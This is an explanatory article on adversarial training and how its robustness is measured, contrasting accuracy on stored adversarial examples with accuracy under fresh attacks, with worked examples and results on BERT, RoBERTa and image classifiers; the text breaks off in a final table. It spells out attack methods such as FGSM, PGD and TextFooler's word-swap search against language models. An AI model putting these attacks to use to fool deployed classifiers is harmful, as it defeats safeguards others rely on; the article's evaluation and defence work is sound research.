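# Adversarial Training on Generated Examples and Robustness to Fresh Attacks

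## What is adversarial training, and how is accuracy under attack measured?

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers alter ordinary inputs until the model gets them wrong, then train it on the altered inputs paired with the right answers. Researchers have used the method on image classifiers, text classifiers, game-playing programs and language-model agents. Bai, Luo and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, count it among the most effective defences. But how effective it looks depends a good deal on the test. A retrained model can be right on nearly all the inputs that fooled the original model and still fail on nearly all the new ones found by running the same attack on the retrained model.

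### Adversarial examples in images and text

An adversarial example is an input altered, within set limits, so that a model gets it wrong even though the right answer has not changed.

The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues then shifted the pixel values up or down by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The altered photograph looks the same to a person, but they report that GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

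Words can't be altered by tiny amounts the way pixels can, so attackers on text usually swap words. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which presents a software toolkit for such attacks, gives an example with a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT. The classifier rates "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% confidence, but replacing "perfect" with "spotless" changes the rating to negative with 100% confidence. In a longer example from *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025), a glowing film review flips from positive (93%) to negative (58%) after swaps such as "incredible" to "astonishing" and "masterful" to "proficient".

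Swapping a word for a near-synonym can change a text's meaning, as "proficient" is fainter praise than "masterful". Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) concluded in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* that between 96% and 99% of the word-swap attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), who built TextFooler, the attack behind the "spotless" example, reported in *Is BERT Really Robust?* that human raters gave the original and altered film reviews the same label 92% of the time. These findings are partly compatible, because a swap can change the sense of a sentence and leave a favourable review favourable. They still conflict somewhat, because the raters also scored the pairs as close in meaning. The label matters most for adversarial training, because if a swap changes the right answer, the retrained model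 learns a mistake.

### What the attacker may change, know and spend

Accuracy under attack can be measured only if the attacker's limits are defined. A threat model specifies these limits, including what an attacker may change, what they may know and what resources they may use.

For images, the usual limit is a cap, $\varepsilon$, on how much any pixel value may change. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) write $S$ for the set of all changes the attacker may make; with a per-pixel cap, $S$ is a small box around "no change". For text, Jin and colleagues instead require a similarity score between the original and altered sentences to stay above a threshold. This limit is looser because another model computes the score and can make mistakes.

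A white-box attack has access to the model's weights, and so to its gradients, while a black-box attack uses only the model's outputs or works through another model. TextFooler is black-box because it relies only on the predicted labels and confidence scores that the model returns for the sentences it submits.

An attacker's effort is measured in gradient steps or queries to the model. Against BERT, TextFooler averaged 166 queries for a one-sentence film review and 1,134 for a full-length one. Accuracy under attack means little unless it is reported with the number of steps or queries allowed, since a model that withstands a hundred queries may be fooled when the attacker is allowed a thousand.

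An attacker who cannot query the target at all can still train a substitute model, generate adversarial examples against it, and use them on the target. This can work because of transfer, which occurs when an adversarial example succeeds against a model other than its source model (the model it was generated against). Goodfellow and colleagues noted that models with different architectures, trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassify the same adversarial example. However, Jin and colleagues found only moderate transfer between text classifiers.

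### How the attacks work

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow and colleagues, changes the input once:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the original input as a list of numbers, $y$ is its right label, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. $L$ is the loss, which training reduces; it is high when the model gives the right label a low probability. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ holds one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel's value increases. The sign function keeps only whether each number is positive, negative or zero, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly $\varepsilon$, in the direction that raises the loss. FGSM changes the input to raise the loss while keeping the weights fixed, whereas ordinary training uses the gradient with respect to the weights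 to lower the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such a tiny change can have a large effect because neural networks behave linearly enough for many small changes to add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, moving each input by $\varepsilon$ in the worst direction shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so the panda example's $\varepsilon$ of 0.007 would shift a linear model's output by about a thousand times the average weight size.

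But networks are not actually linear, and the gradient at $x$ becomes a poor guide as the input moves away from $x$. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x^t$ is the input after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $x+S$ is the set of inputs within the attacker's reach. The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ moves any point outside that set to the nearest point inside it. For example, if the cap is 8 brightness levels out of 255 and the step size is 2, a pixel that rises at every step reaches the cap after four steps. A fifth step would put it 10 levels above its original value, so the projection brings it back to 8. FGSM is the special case of a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original input.

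Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starting points inside the allowed set and kept reaching similar loss values. They conjectured from this that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD, though they said that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

Neither formula applies directly to words, because a small step from "perfect" along the gradient doesn't land on another word, so TextFooler searches for replacements instead. It deletes each word in turn to find which ones change the model's confidence most. Starting with the most influential word, it considers up to 50 near-synonyms and discards those with the wrong part of speech or too low a sentence-similarity score. If any of the remaining candidates flip the label, TextFooler chooses the one among them that is closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the candidate that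 most lowers confidence in the correct label and moves on to the next word.

### Offline and online training

With an attack in hand there are two quite different ways to train on its output, and the literature uses "adversarial training" for both. Offline adversarial training goes like this:

1. Train a model, $f_0$, on the original data.
2. Run the attack against $f_0$ on the training inputs and keep the altered inputs that $f_0$ gets wrong.
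3. Give each altered input the label of the original it came from.
4. Add these examples to the original data and train again, which gives a new model, $f_1$.

Jin and colleagues followed this recipe, training BERT from scratch on the enlarged data. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, call it "adversarial data augmentation" to distinguish it from gradient-based adversarial training. Step 2 happens only once, so the examples record the mistakes of $f_0$, and $f_1$ is a different model that may well make different ones.

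Online adversarial training runs the attack again at every training step. The trainer takes a batch of inputs, attacks the model as it currently stands, updates the weights on the results, and makes new examples for the next batch. Mądry and colleagues state the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss when every input has the most damaging change the attacker is allowed to make. Here $\delta$ is the change, and $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over inputs and labels drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training.

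The same notation makes plain what offline training leaves out. Write $\delta_0(x)$ for the change that the attack found against the old weights $\theta_0$. On the adversarial part of its data, offline training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta,\, x+\delta_0(x),\, y)\big]$$

and $\delta_0(x)$ stays put however far $\theta$ moves. The maximisation has dropped out. The weights only have to handle one particular altered copy of each input, and nothing in the objective concerns the rest of $S$.

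Online training also has a weakness, because no practical attack computes the inner maximum exactly. If the true maximum were low for an input, no allowed change could fool the model on it. But the trainer sees only the loss that the attack reached, which can be low because the attack is weak. This happens under gradient masking, where the gradient misleads the attack even though adversarial examples remain nearby.

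According to Bai and colleagues, online training with PGD takes 3 to 30 times as long as standard training. Training on text can be even slower. At 1,134 queries per review, a single pass of TextFooler over the 25,000 training reviews in IMDB, a standard film-review dataset, would take about 28 million queries. To limit this computation, the toolkit from Morris and colleagues first trains on clean data for a number of epochs (full passes through the data), then replaces the dataset with an adversarial version and regenerates that version periodically against the current model.

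The two founding papers on adversarial training both updated their adversarial examples during training, so offline training seems not to have come first, although it looks simpler. Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who drew attention to adversarial examples in deep networks in 2013, trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs and continually replaced a random part of their pool of adversarial examples with new ones. Generating each example required a slow constrained optimisation, which FGSM replaced with one gradient computation. Goodfellow and colleagues could then train on a loss that gave equal weight to the clean input and its FGSM version, and they wrote that "we continually update our supply of adversarial examples".

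### Fixed-set and fresh-attack accuracy

Suppose that somebody has retrained $f_0$ into $f_1$ and wants to know whether it worked. Write $A(f, x)$ for the altered input that the attack returns when it runs on test input $x$ against model $f$. There are two natural things to compute:

- **Fixed-set accuracy**: the share of test inputs for which $f_1\big(A(f_0, x)\big) = y$.
- **Fresh-attack accuracy**: the share of test inputs for which $f_1\big(A(f_1, x)\big) = y$.

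The formulas differ by one subscript. Fixed-set accuracy reuses examples that the attack generated earlier against the old model or some other model, so it in effect measures how poorly those examples transfer to $f_1$. Fresh-attack accuracy is measured by running the attack again on $f_1$ itself, as a real attacker with access to $f_1$ would.

An invented case with five film reviews shows how far apart the two can be. The original model got all five "old swaps" wrong.

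| Test review and right label | Old swap, found against the original model | Retrained model | New swap, found against the retrained model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a moving story" (positive) | moving → touching | right | story → tale | wrong |
| "a dull script" (negative) | dull → drab | right | script → screenplay | wrong |
| "superb acting" (positive) | superb → splendid | right | acting → performing | wrong |
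| "a clumsy ending" (negative) | clumsy → awkward | wrong | clumsy → awkward | wrong |
| "a tedious sequel" (negative) | tedious → tiresome | right | none found | right |
| **Accuracy** | | **80%** (fixed-set) | | **20%** (fresh-attack) |

After retraining, the model handles "touching", "drab", "splendid" and "tiresome". In three of the five reviews, however, the attack found another word to swap. With real classifiers, accuracy under a fresh attack can be close to zero.

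Under the same threat model, any old example that still fools the retrained model is also available to a fresh attack. Accuracy under a perfectly thorough fresh attack therefore can't be higher than accuracy on the fixed set of old examples. If a reported fresh-attack accuracy is higher than the fixed-set accuracy on the same test inputs, the most likely explanation is that the fresh attack searched badly.

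Fixed-set accuracy also depends on which examples the set contains. If it contains only successful attacks, as in the table, the original model scores 0% by construction, and any other model will look like an improvement. If it contains one entry for every test input, including those where the attack failed, the original model's fixed-set accuracy equals its own fresh-attack accuracy, which is a fairer baseline. Attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended wrong behaviour, also depends on which inputs are counted, since some researchers exclude those the model already got wrong before the attack.

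Bai and colleagues define adversarial robustness as accuracy on test data attacked in a white-box setting, which amounts to fresh-attack accuracy. In text classification, published work has used both procedures, which Si and colleagues call "Static Attack Evaluation" and "Targeted Attack Evaluation". Si and colleagues list papers that used each, but some papers did not specify which, and they had to email some of the authors to find out.

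## How much of the gain survives when the attack is run again?

Si and colleagues measured how much the choice of test matters. They used BERT and RoBERTa, a later model with the same architecture but longer pretraining. Both are small by current standards (this version of BERT has 110 million parameters), so the results are of historical interest and provide little direct evidence about language-model agents such as Google's Gemini.

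### A new random seed and no adversarial training

Si and colleagues began with a control that involved no adversarial training. They fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, a set of single-sentence film reviews labelled positive or negative, and attacked it with TextFooler. Accuracy fell from 92.04% to 5.66%, and they kept the attacked sentences as a fixed test set. They then fine-tuned BERT twice more on the same clean data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which controls random parts of training such as the order of the examples. These two models scored 45.36% and 45.80% on the fixed set. When TextFooler was run on each of them directly, accuracy was 3.46% and 2.97%, slightly worse than the original model's.

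They repeated the experiment with RoBERTa, with the longer IMDB reviews, and with a second attack called PWWS. PWWS works much like TextFooler, but it takes synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, and has no sentence-similarity check.

| Model and data | Attack | Original model | Two reseeded models, fixed set | Same two models, fresh attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | PWWS | 19.17% | 44.98%, 45.63% | 18.73%, 20.26% |
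| BERT, SST-2 | TextFooler | 5.66% | 45.36%, 45.80% | 3.46%, 2.97% |
| BERT, IMDB | PWWS | 23.36% | 69.88%, 65.78% | 25.61%, 30.12% |
| BERT, IMDB | TextFooler | 3.48% | 76.64%, 76.23% | 1.64%, 2.46% |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | PWWS | 25.48% | 50.47%, 50.69% | 31.03%, 32.13% |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | TextFooler | 3.29% | 41.63%, 40.91% | 5.82%, 9.34% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | PWWS | 15.98% | 65.57%, 73.36% | 27.46%, 17.21% |
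| RoBERTa, IMDB | TextFooler | 1.84% | 77.46%, 76.64% | 3.48%, 2.87% |

So anyone who retrains a model for any reason can expect a gain of 25 to 75 points on the old adversarial examples. Si and colleagues concluded that the attack finds weaknesses specific to the model it runs against, even when another model differs only in its random seed. Earlier results from Jin and colleagues suggest the same is true across architectures. An LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text word by word, correctly classified 85.1% of the adversarial IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT. When TextFooler attacked the LSTM directly, the LSTM's accuracy was 0.3%.

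The last column of the table also shows how much fresh-attack accuracy varies by chance. Three undefended RoBERTa models ranged from 3.29% to 9.34% on SST-2 under TextFooler, and from 15.98% to 27.46% on IMDB under PWWS. A five-point gain from a defence trained only once may therefore be due to chance.

### Offline training under a fresh attack

Si and colleagues then trained both models offline against each attack. They say the retrained models did well on the fixed set but give no figures. Given the control result, a high score there would mean little. Results under a fresh attack were mixed. AG News, the third dataset in the table below, consists of news stories that the model sorts into four topics.

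| Model and data | PWWS, ordinary training | PWWS, offline adversarial training | TextFooler, ordinary training | TextFooler, offline adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 14.83% | 27.18% | 2.97% | 9.01% |
| BERT, IMDB | 24.18% | 25.82% | 1.64% | 3.07% |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 28.39% | 25.26% | 5.44% | 9.67% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 28.07% | 24.80% | 6.35% | 12.50% |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 47.50% | 66.97% | 25.53% | 44.61% |

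The gains for BERT on SST-2 look real, because none of the undefended BERT models came near the retrained model's accuracy of 27.18% under PWWS or 9.01% under TextFooler. But the retrained model still fails on about ten out of eleven sentences under TextFooler. RoBERTa's changes on SST-2 (one down, one up) and BERT's on IMDB are about as large as the differences between seeds. The IMDB figures also come from only 488 reviews, because attacking all 25,000 in the test set would have taken too long.

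AG News is the exception, with a gain of about 19 points under both attacks. Si and colleagues didn't rerun that dataset with new seeds, but the gain is probably too large to be noise. The test sample of roughly 760 stories gives a sampling error of about two points, and changing the seed in their other experiments never moved fresh-attack accuracy by more than about 12 points. The gain seems to conflict with their conclusion that ordinary offline training is "actually ineffective", which they reached on the two sets of film reviews. The difference may arise because a story's topic depends on many of its words, while a review's sentiment can depend on a few. Jin and colleagues found that TextFooler had to change 22% of the words in an AG News story to fool BERT, compared with 6% in an IMDB review.

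Accuracy also doesn't measure the full effect of retraining. When PWWS attacked the retrained RoBERTa on IMDB, accuracy was slightly lower than before retraining, but the attack replaced an average of 49% of the words, up from 37%. A reader is more likely to notice the changes when half the words in a review have been replaced. If the threat model had capped the share of words the attack could change, the retrained model might well have been more accurate than the original.

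### Blending the examples

Si and colleagues blamed the weak results on coverage. Take a sentence with ten replaceable words and five candidate synonyms for each. It has $6^{10}$ versions, about 60 million, and offline training typically includes one or two of them. Their remedy, which they named AMDA, creates extra training examples by blending pairs of existing ones, a technique known as mixup. Words have no average, so they blend the vectors that represent the two texts inside the network:

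$$\hat{h} = \lambda h_i + (1-\lambda)\,h_j, \qquad \hat{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)\,y_j$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the vectors for texts $i$ and $j$ at one of the network's upper layers, and $y_i$ and $y_j$ are their labels, written as lists of probabilities. The weight $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. For example, if text $i$ is an adversarial version of a positive review, text $j$ is an ordinary negative review and $\lambda$ is 0.7, the target output for the blend is 70% positive and 30% negative. Either text in a pair may be original or adversarial. Training minimises the usual loss on the unblended examples plus a penalty for the difference between the model's predictions on the blends and the blended labels. One version of AMDA blends only the vector that summarises the whole text, and the other blends the vectors of all the words.

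Both versions beat plain offline training in all ten comparisons, with little or no loss of accuracy on clean text. The largest gain was for RoBERTa on IMDB under TextFooler, from 6.35% with ordinary training to 51.84% with word-level blending. Si and colleagues highlight that gain in their introduction, but it makes the method look better than it is. The same version raised BERT only from 1.64% to 4.51% on the same reviews. On SST-2 under TextFooler, neither version got either model above 17.35%.

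It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the adversarial examples. Mixup on clean data alone brought RoBERTa to about 22% on IMDB under TextFooler, well above the 12.50% from offline adversarial training. On AG News, however, mixup alone did almost nothing, and most of the gain came from the adversarial examples.

A better search might also bring the 51.84% down. TextFooler and PWWS search greedily, settling one word at a time without going back. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi et al., 2019) kept the WordNet synonyms that PWWS uses but replaced its greedy search with particle swarm optimisation, in which a population of candidate sentences moves towards the best ones found so far. Against an ordinary BERT on IMDB, this raised the attack's success rate from 73.0% to 96.2%. None of these experiments tested such a search against a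 model trained with AMDA.

Si and colleagues found no consistent gain from making adversarial versions of a larger share of the training set. With RoBERTa on SST-2, generating new examples against the current model at each epoch worked worse than generating them once. With summary-vector blending, accuracy dropped from 41.85% to 28.78% under PWWS and from 16.80% to 7.69% under TextFooler. Their explanation, which they did not test, is that the early epochs attack a model that has barely learned the task, so the examples are too easy. Other forms of online training for text don't have this problem if they start from a model that is already trained.

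### What the designers of attacks found

People who design text attacks often end their papers with a retraining experiment, to show that their examples have uses beyond breaking models. Several of them then attacked the retrained model again. Jin and colleagues reran TextFooler on MR, another set of one-sentence film reviews, and on SNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Zang and colleagues reran their full attack, Sememe+PSO, which combines the swarm search with a larger stock of substitutes. It can replace a word with any other word that a dictionary of basic units of meaning describes in the same way.

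Three later attacks differ in what they optimise or in the information available to them. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma et al., 2020) uses an untuned BERT to suggest replacement words that fit the context, then tries them. HydraText, from *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization* (Liu, Lu et al., 2021), uses an evolutionary search that tries to fool the model while changing few words and little of the meaning. *LimeAttack* (Zhu, Zhao et al., 2023) uses only the predicted label, without a confidence score, and works with few queries.

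| Source and attack | Model and data | Measure | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, TextFooler | BERT, MR | accuracy | 11.5% | 18.7% |
| Jin and colleagues, TextFooler | BERT, SNLI | accuracy | 4.0% | 8.3% |
| Li and colleagues, BERT-Attack | BERT, MNLI | accuracy | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Zang and colleagues, Sememe+PSO | BiLSTM, SST-2 | attack success | 93.80% | 90.87% |
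| Liu and colleagues, HydraText | BERT, IMDB | attack success | 100.00% | 96.12% |
| Liu and colleagues, HydraText | BERT, MR | attack success | 86.12% | 82.50% |
| Zhu and colleagues, LimeAttack | CNN, MR | attack success | 38.18% | 35.09% |

Apart from BERT-Attack's, these changes run from about three to seven points. They are all improvements, and five groups using different attacks are unlikely to have been lucky every time, though groups whose retraining failed may have left the experiment out. But the groups describe their gains generously. Liu and colleagues report "notable robustness improvement" for a BERT model that HydraText still fools on 96 out of 100 IMDB reviews. Their claim is better supported by the share of words HydraText had to change, which rose from 3.74% to 5.88%, or from about eight words to thirteen in an average IMDB review.

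LimeAttack's low success rate after retraining comes mostly from the limits on the attacker. It averaged 22 queries per text before retraining and 25 after. When Zhu and colleagues lifted the query limit in a separate test against an ordinary CNN on the same dataset, the attack succeeded 62.5% of the time and averaged 269 queries. They don't report how the retrained model performs against this stronger version.

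Bad labels may partly explain why the gains are small. Zang and colleagues retrained on 692 adversarial examples, a tenth the size of the original training set. They also asked people to label a sample of the attack's output, and only 70.5% of the examples built against this model kept their original label, compared with 90.0% for unaltered sentences. When they hand-picked 692 examples that kept the right label, the attack's success rate fell by 4.33 points instead of 2.93, but the attack still succeeded nearly nine times out of ten.

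### Which test did BERT-Attack use?

The largest gain in the table, from 7.9% to 23.1%, is hard to interpret because Li and colleagues describe the test ambiguously. They fine-tuned BERT further on adversarial examples from the training set of MNLI, a task like SNLI with more varied texts, and then tested it "on the test set used before". That could mean the old adversarial examples, in which case, given the control by Si and colleagues, the gain would not be evidence of robustness to a fresh attack.

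Li and colleagues seem to have run a fresh attack on the retrained model. The share of words changed rose from 8.8% to 10.5% after retraining, whereas a stored set of altered sentences would normally keep the same share. They also write that the attack "becomes more difficult", which makes sense only if they ran it. A score of 23.1% would be strangely low on old examples, because BERT-large, a bigger model with no adversarial training, got about 43% of the MNLI examples built against the smaller BERT right. The "test set used before" is most likely the same set of original sentences, attacked again. Si and colleagues list the paper among those that regenerate the attack for each model.

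So this is a real gain of 15 points, though the model loses half a point on clean text. It is less certain what the model learned, because human judges agreed with the official label on 90% of the original MNLI sentence pairs but on only 70% of the altered ones. Some of the examples counted as successful attacks, and some of those used for retraining, probably carry the wrong label.

### The same comparison with images

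Thakur, Ding and Li (2020), in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested retraining on an image classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They generated 50,000 adversarial training images with one of two strong white-box attacks, DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner, added them to the original 50,000 and retrained the network. With either attack, the retrained network correctly classified about 90% of the stored adversarial test images, nearly matching its accuracy on clean images. When they ran the attacks again on the retrained network, both fooled it 99% of the time.

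The contrast is starker than in text, but the choice of attacks partly explains it. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner look for the smallest change that works, with no fixed cap on its size, so they succeed against almost any network. Thakur and colleagues report only the success rate, which would have stayed at 99% even if retraining had doubled the size of the change the attacks needed.

Retraining also made two other attacks less effective. FGSM fooled the original network on 92.82% of images and the retrained one on 44.72%. For an attack that adds one fixed pattern to every image, the rate fell from 82% to 13%. The number of training images made little difference here too. After retraining on 9,000 FGSM images, FGSM's success rate was 47.8%, slightly higher than with 50,000. Thakur and colleagues conclude that retraining easily protects a network against attackers who can't see its gradients,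 but they tested only one attack of that kind. The FGSM result warrants even more caution because it may reflect gradient masking.

### When the attack changes slightly

Most of these experiments used the same attack for training and testing. Zang and colleagues also tested retrained models against other attacks. Retraining on PWWS examples cut the success rate of PWWS by 3.50 points but raised that of Sememe+PSO by 0.03. Retraining on Sememe+PSO examples cut the success rates of both, and of a third attack, by about three points each. Sememe+PSO examples may help more because that attack has more substitutes to choose from, about eleven per word on SST-2 compared with three for PWWS. But these differences are only a few points on 1,000 test sentences, without repeated runs, so they are weak evidence.

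*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) gives clearer evidence. It tested models on SQuAD, where a model answers questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Jia and Liang left each original paragraph intact and added a distractor, a sentence that resembles an answer to the question but isn't one. If the question is "When did the bridge in Leeds open?", a distractor might be "The tunnel in York opened in 1931." They generated the distractors with a set of rules, and crowdworkers corrected the grammar. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the right one, fell from 75% to 36%.

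Jia and Liang then retrained a model on paragraphs with distractors written by the same rules. It recovered most of its lost score on new test paragraphs of that kind. Next they changed the rules slightly, putting the distractor at the start of the paragraph instead of the end and drawing the false answers from a different list. On these paragraphs the retrained model did almost as badly as one that had never seen a distractor. It had apparently learned to discount the last sentence and recognise the stock false answers, shortcuts that work on the training data without improving reading comprehension.

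Moving the distractor and changing the false answers was enough to make the retrained model fail, without any search for its weak points. Later researchers attributed this failure to the training examples and tried to vary them. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) describes one such variant, AddSent-Diverse, which generates more diverse distractors so that models can't rely on superficial clues.

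## Why does a fixed set overstate robustness?

A retrained model can score well on stored adversarial examples for reasons that have little to do with robustness. The attack kept those examples because they fooled one particular model. They are also a tiny part of what the threat model allows, and retraining can fix the model's errors on them while creating new ones nearby. Each of these reasons can only make the fixed-set score overstate robustness.

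### One point in the allowed set

Worst-case accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model gets right under every change the attacker may make:

$$W(f) = \Pr\big[f(x+\delta)=y \ \text{ for every } \delta \in S\big]$$

A stored example is the single point $x+\delta_0(x)$, where $\delta_0(x)$ is the change that the attack found against the original model. Since $\delta_0(x)$ belongs to $S$, a retrained model $f_1$ that is right everywhere in $x+S$ must be right on the stored example too. The reverse doesn't follow. On the same test inputs, therefore,

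$$W(f_1) \;\le\; \Pr\big[f_1(x+\delta_0(x))=y\big]$$

and the right-hand side is the fixed-set accuracy.

The same argument applies to any change a fresh attack finds against $f_1$, so fresh-attack accuracy is also an upper limit on worst-case accuracy. It is usually much closer to worst-case accuracy than fixed-set accuracy is, because the attack searches for errors of the model under test. A weak search can miss errors, which leaves the limit well above worst-case accuracy.

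### A linear example

Suppose a linear classifier has 100 features, and each weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. The margin is its score in favour of the right label, so it is positive when the classifier is right. A clean input has a margin of 1.5, and the attacker may change each feature by up to 0.25. The worst attack moves every feature by 0.25 against the sign of its weight, which lowers the margin by 100 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5. The margin is then −1.0, so the predicted label flips.

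Now suppose that retraining reverses 30 of the 100 signs and leaves the sizes of the weights and the clean margin unchanged. The old change still reduces the margin on 70 features, but it now increases it on the other 30. The net reduction is (70 − 30) × 0.025 = 1.0, which leaves a margin of 0.5, so the model classifies the stored example correctly. An attacker who can see the new weights can reverse the change on those 30 features and reduce the margin by 2.5 again, so the worst case has not improved.

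In general, if the old weights are $w_i$ and the new ones $w'_i$, the two costs are

$$\text{old change: } \varepsilon \sum_i w'_i \operatorname{sign}(w_i) \qquad\qquad \text{worst change: } \varepsilon \sum_i |w'_i|$$

When no weight is zero, these are equal only if every sign matches. The fixed set also overstates how large a change the model tolerates. The label flips along the old direction only when the allowed change exceeds 0.375 per feature, but it flips along the new worst direction once the allowed change exceeds 0.15.

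### Examples chosen to fool one model

The attack built the old change to fit the old weights, so it will fit almost any other weights less well. This selection effect raises the score even when nobody has tried to make the model robust, which is why Si and colleagues could raise BERT's score on stored film reviews from about 6% to 45% just by changing the random seed.

The size of the effect probably depends on when the attack stops. In the linear example, the attack used its whole allowance, so 21 of the 100 signs would have to reverse before the old change failed. An attack that stopped as soon as the label flipped would alter only 61 features and leave the margin at −0.025. Reversing any one of those 61 signs would then correct the error. TextFooler stops at the first flip, whereas FGSM uses the full allowance on every input.

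An experiment from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* fits this account. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each with a different random seed, and combined them into an ensemble. FGSM examples built against the whole ensemble gave it an error rate of 91.1%, and examples built against only one member still gave 87.9%. The attacked network contributes to the ensemble's answer, which slightly weakens the test, but it is only one of twelve. Unlike the altered film reviews, examples aimed at one seed lost very little of their effect against the others.

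### One variant in sixty million

Even an adversarial example that transfers well is only one of many possible variants of an input. For a sentence with ten replaceable words and five synonyms for each, offline training may add just one of the $6^{10}$ = 60,466,176 versions. Checks on grammar and meaning would rule out many, but about 60,000 would remain even if only one in a thousand passed. A small CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values. If each can move by up to 8 brightness levels in either direction, the number of possible variants has about 3,780 digits.

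These counts overstate the problem, since a model that learns from one variant usually gets similar ones right too. A more useful count is how many added examples would rule out every fragile model. Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*, worked this out for linear classifiers, where margin now means the distance from the boundary to the nearest training input. With $d$ features, at least $d+1$ added points are necessary, because with fewer, some classifier that fits all the data has a boundary running through a training input. If placed perfectly, $d+1$ points are enough, but placing them that way requires knowing the most robust boundary in advance.

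Random noise does far worse. If the added points are training inputs shifted by noise of length $r$ in random directions, Rajput and colleagues show that with probability at least $1-p$ the guaranteed margin is no more than

$$r\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N + 2\ln(1/p)}{d}}$$

where $N$ is the number of added points. For a million noisy copies of CIFAR-sized images, this comes to about 11% of $r$ at 99% probability. Getting close to $r$ would take a number of copies that grows exponentially with $d$. Larger noise can guarantee more with fewer copies, up to the point where the two classes start to overlap. All of this concerns what the data alone can guarantee, and a training algorithm may well settle on a better boundary than the data force on it.

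The linear example shows why random noise is inefficient. If each feature moves up or down by 0.25 at random, most of the effects cancel out, and only about one such change in seven billion flips the label. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on noise did little to reduce errors on FGSM examples. Their ordinary MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of these examples. The error rate was 86.2% after training on noise that moved every pixel up or down by the full amount allowed, and 90.4% after training on noise of varying size.

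A model can resist almost every allowed change and still have a worst-case accuracy of zero. Resisting every change can also take far more data than resisting almost every change. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a class of models for which resisting all but a small share of changes takes no more examples than ordinary learning, and notes that learning to resist every change can be impossible with any amount of data.

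### Errors that move

If one batch of examples leaves too much uncovered, the natural remedy is to repeat the process by attacking the retrained model, adding the new examples to the old ones and retraining on everything. In *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019) studied this loop for linear classifiers and found that it can fail for a very long time.

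Charles and colleagues give an example with two training inputs, one per class, on opposite sides of the origin. In each round, the attacker shifts both inputs as far as the rules allow towards the wrong side of the current boundary, and the shifted copies permanently join the training set. The trainer then picks any boundary that correctly classifies everything collected so far. They prove that a boundary very close to the original inputs can remain available for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of features. This is possible because a space with many dimensions has exponentially many directions at wide angles to one another, so each new boundary can face a new direction that the stored examples don't rule out. Each model in the sequence scores 100% on the examples stored so far, but a fresh attack still fools it.

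This is a worst case, since the proof lets the trainer make the most fragile choice in every round, which real training algorithms don't do. Charles and colleagues show that gradient descent on examples freshly generated at each step finds a boundary that the attacker can't push examples across, and that the number of steps needed grows only polynomially as the task gets tighter. For linear models, the outcome therefore depends on how the trainer uses the examples as well as on how many there are. The proof doesn't extend to deep networks.

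### Cross-model error rates on MNIST

This account implies that fixed-set and fresh-attack results should be closer together if the trainer never stores examples and keeps making new ones against the current model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained this way and reported results for all four combinations of model and source model. They used FGSM with an allowance of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is large but leaves the digits readable.

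| FGSM examples generated against | Error of the original model | Error of the adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| the original model | 89.4% | 19.6% |
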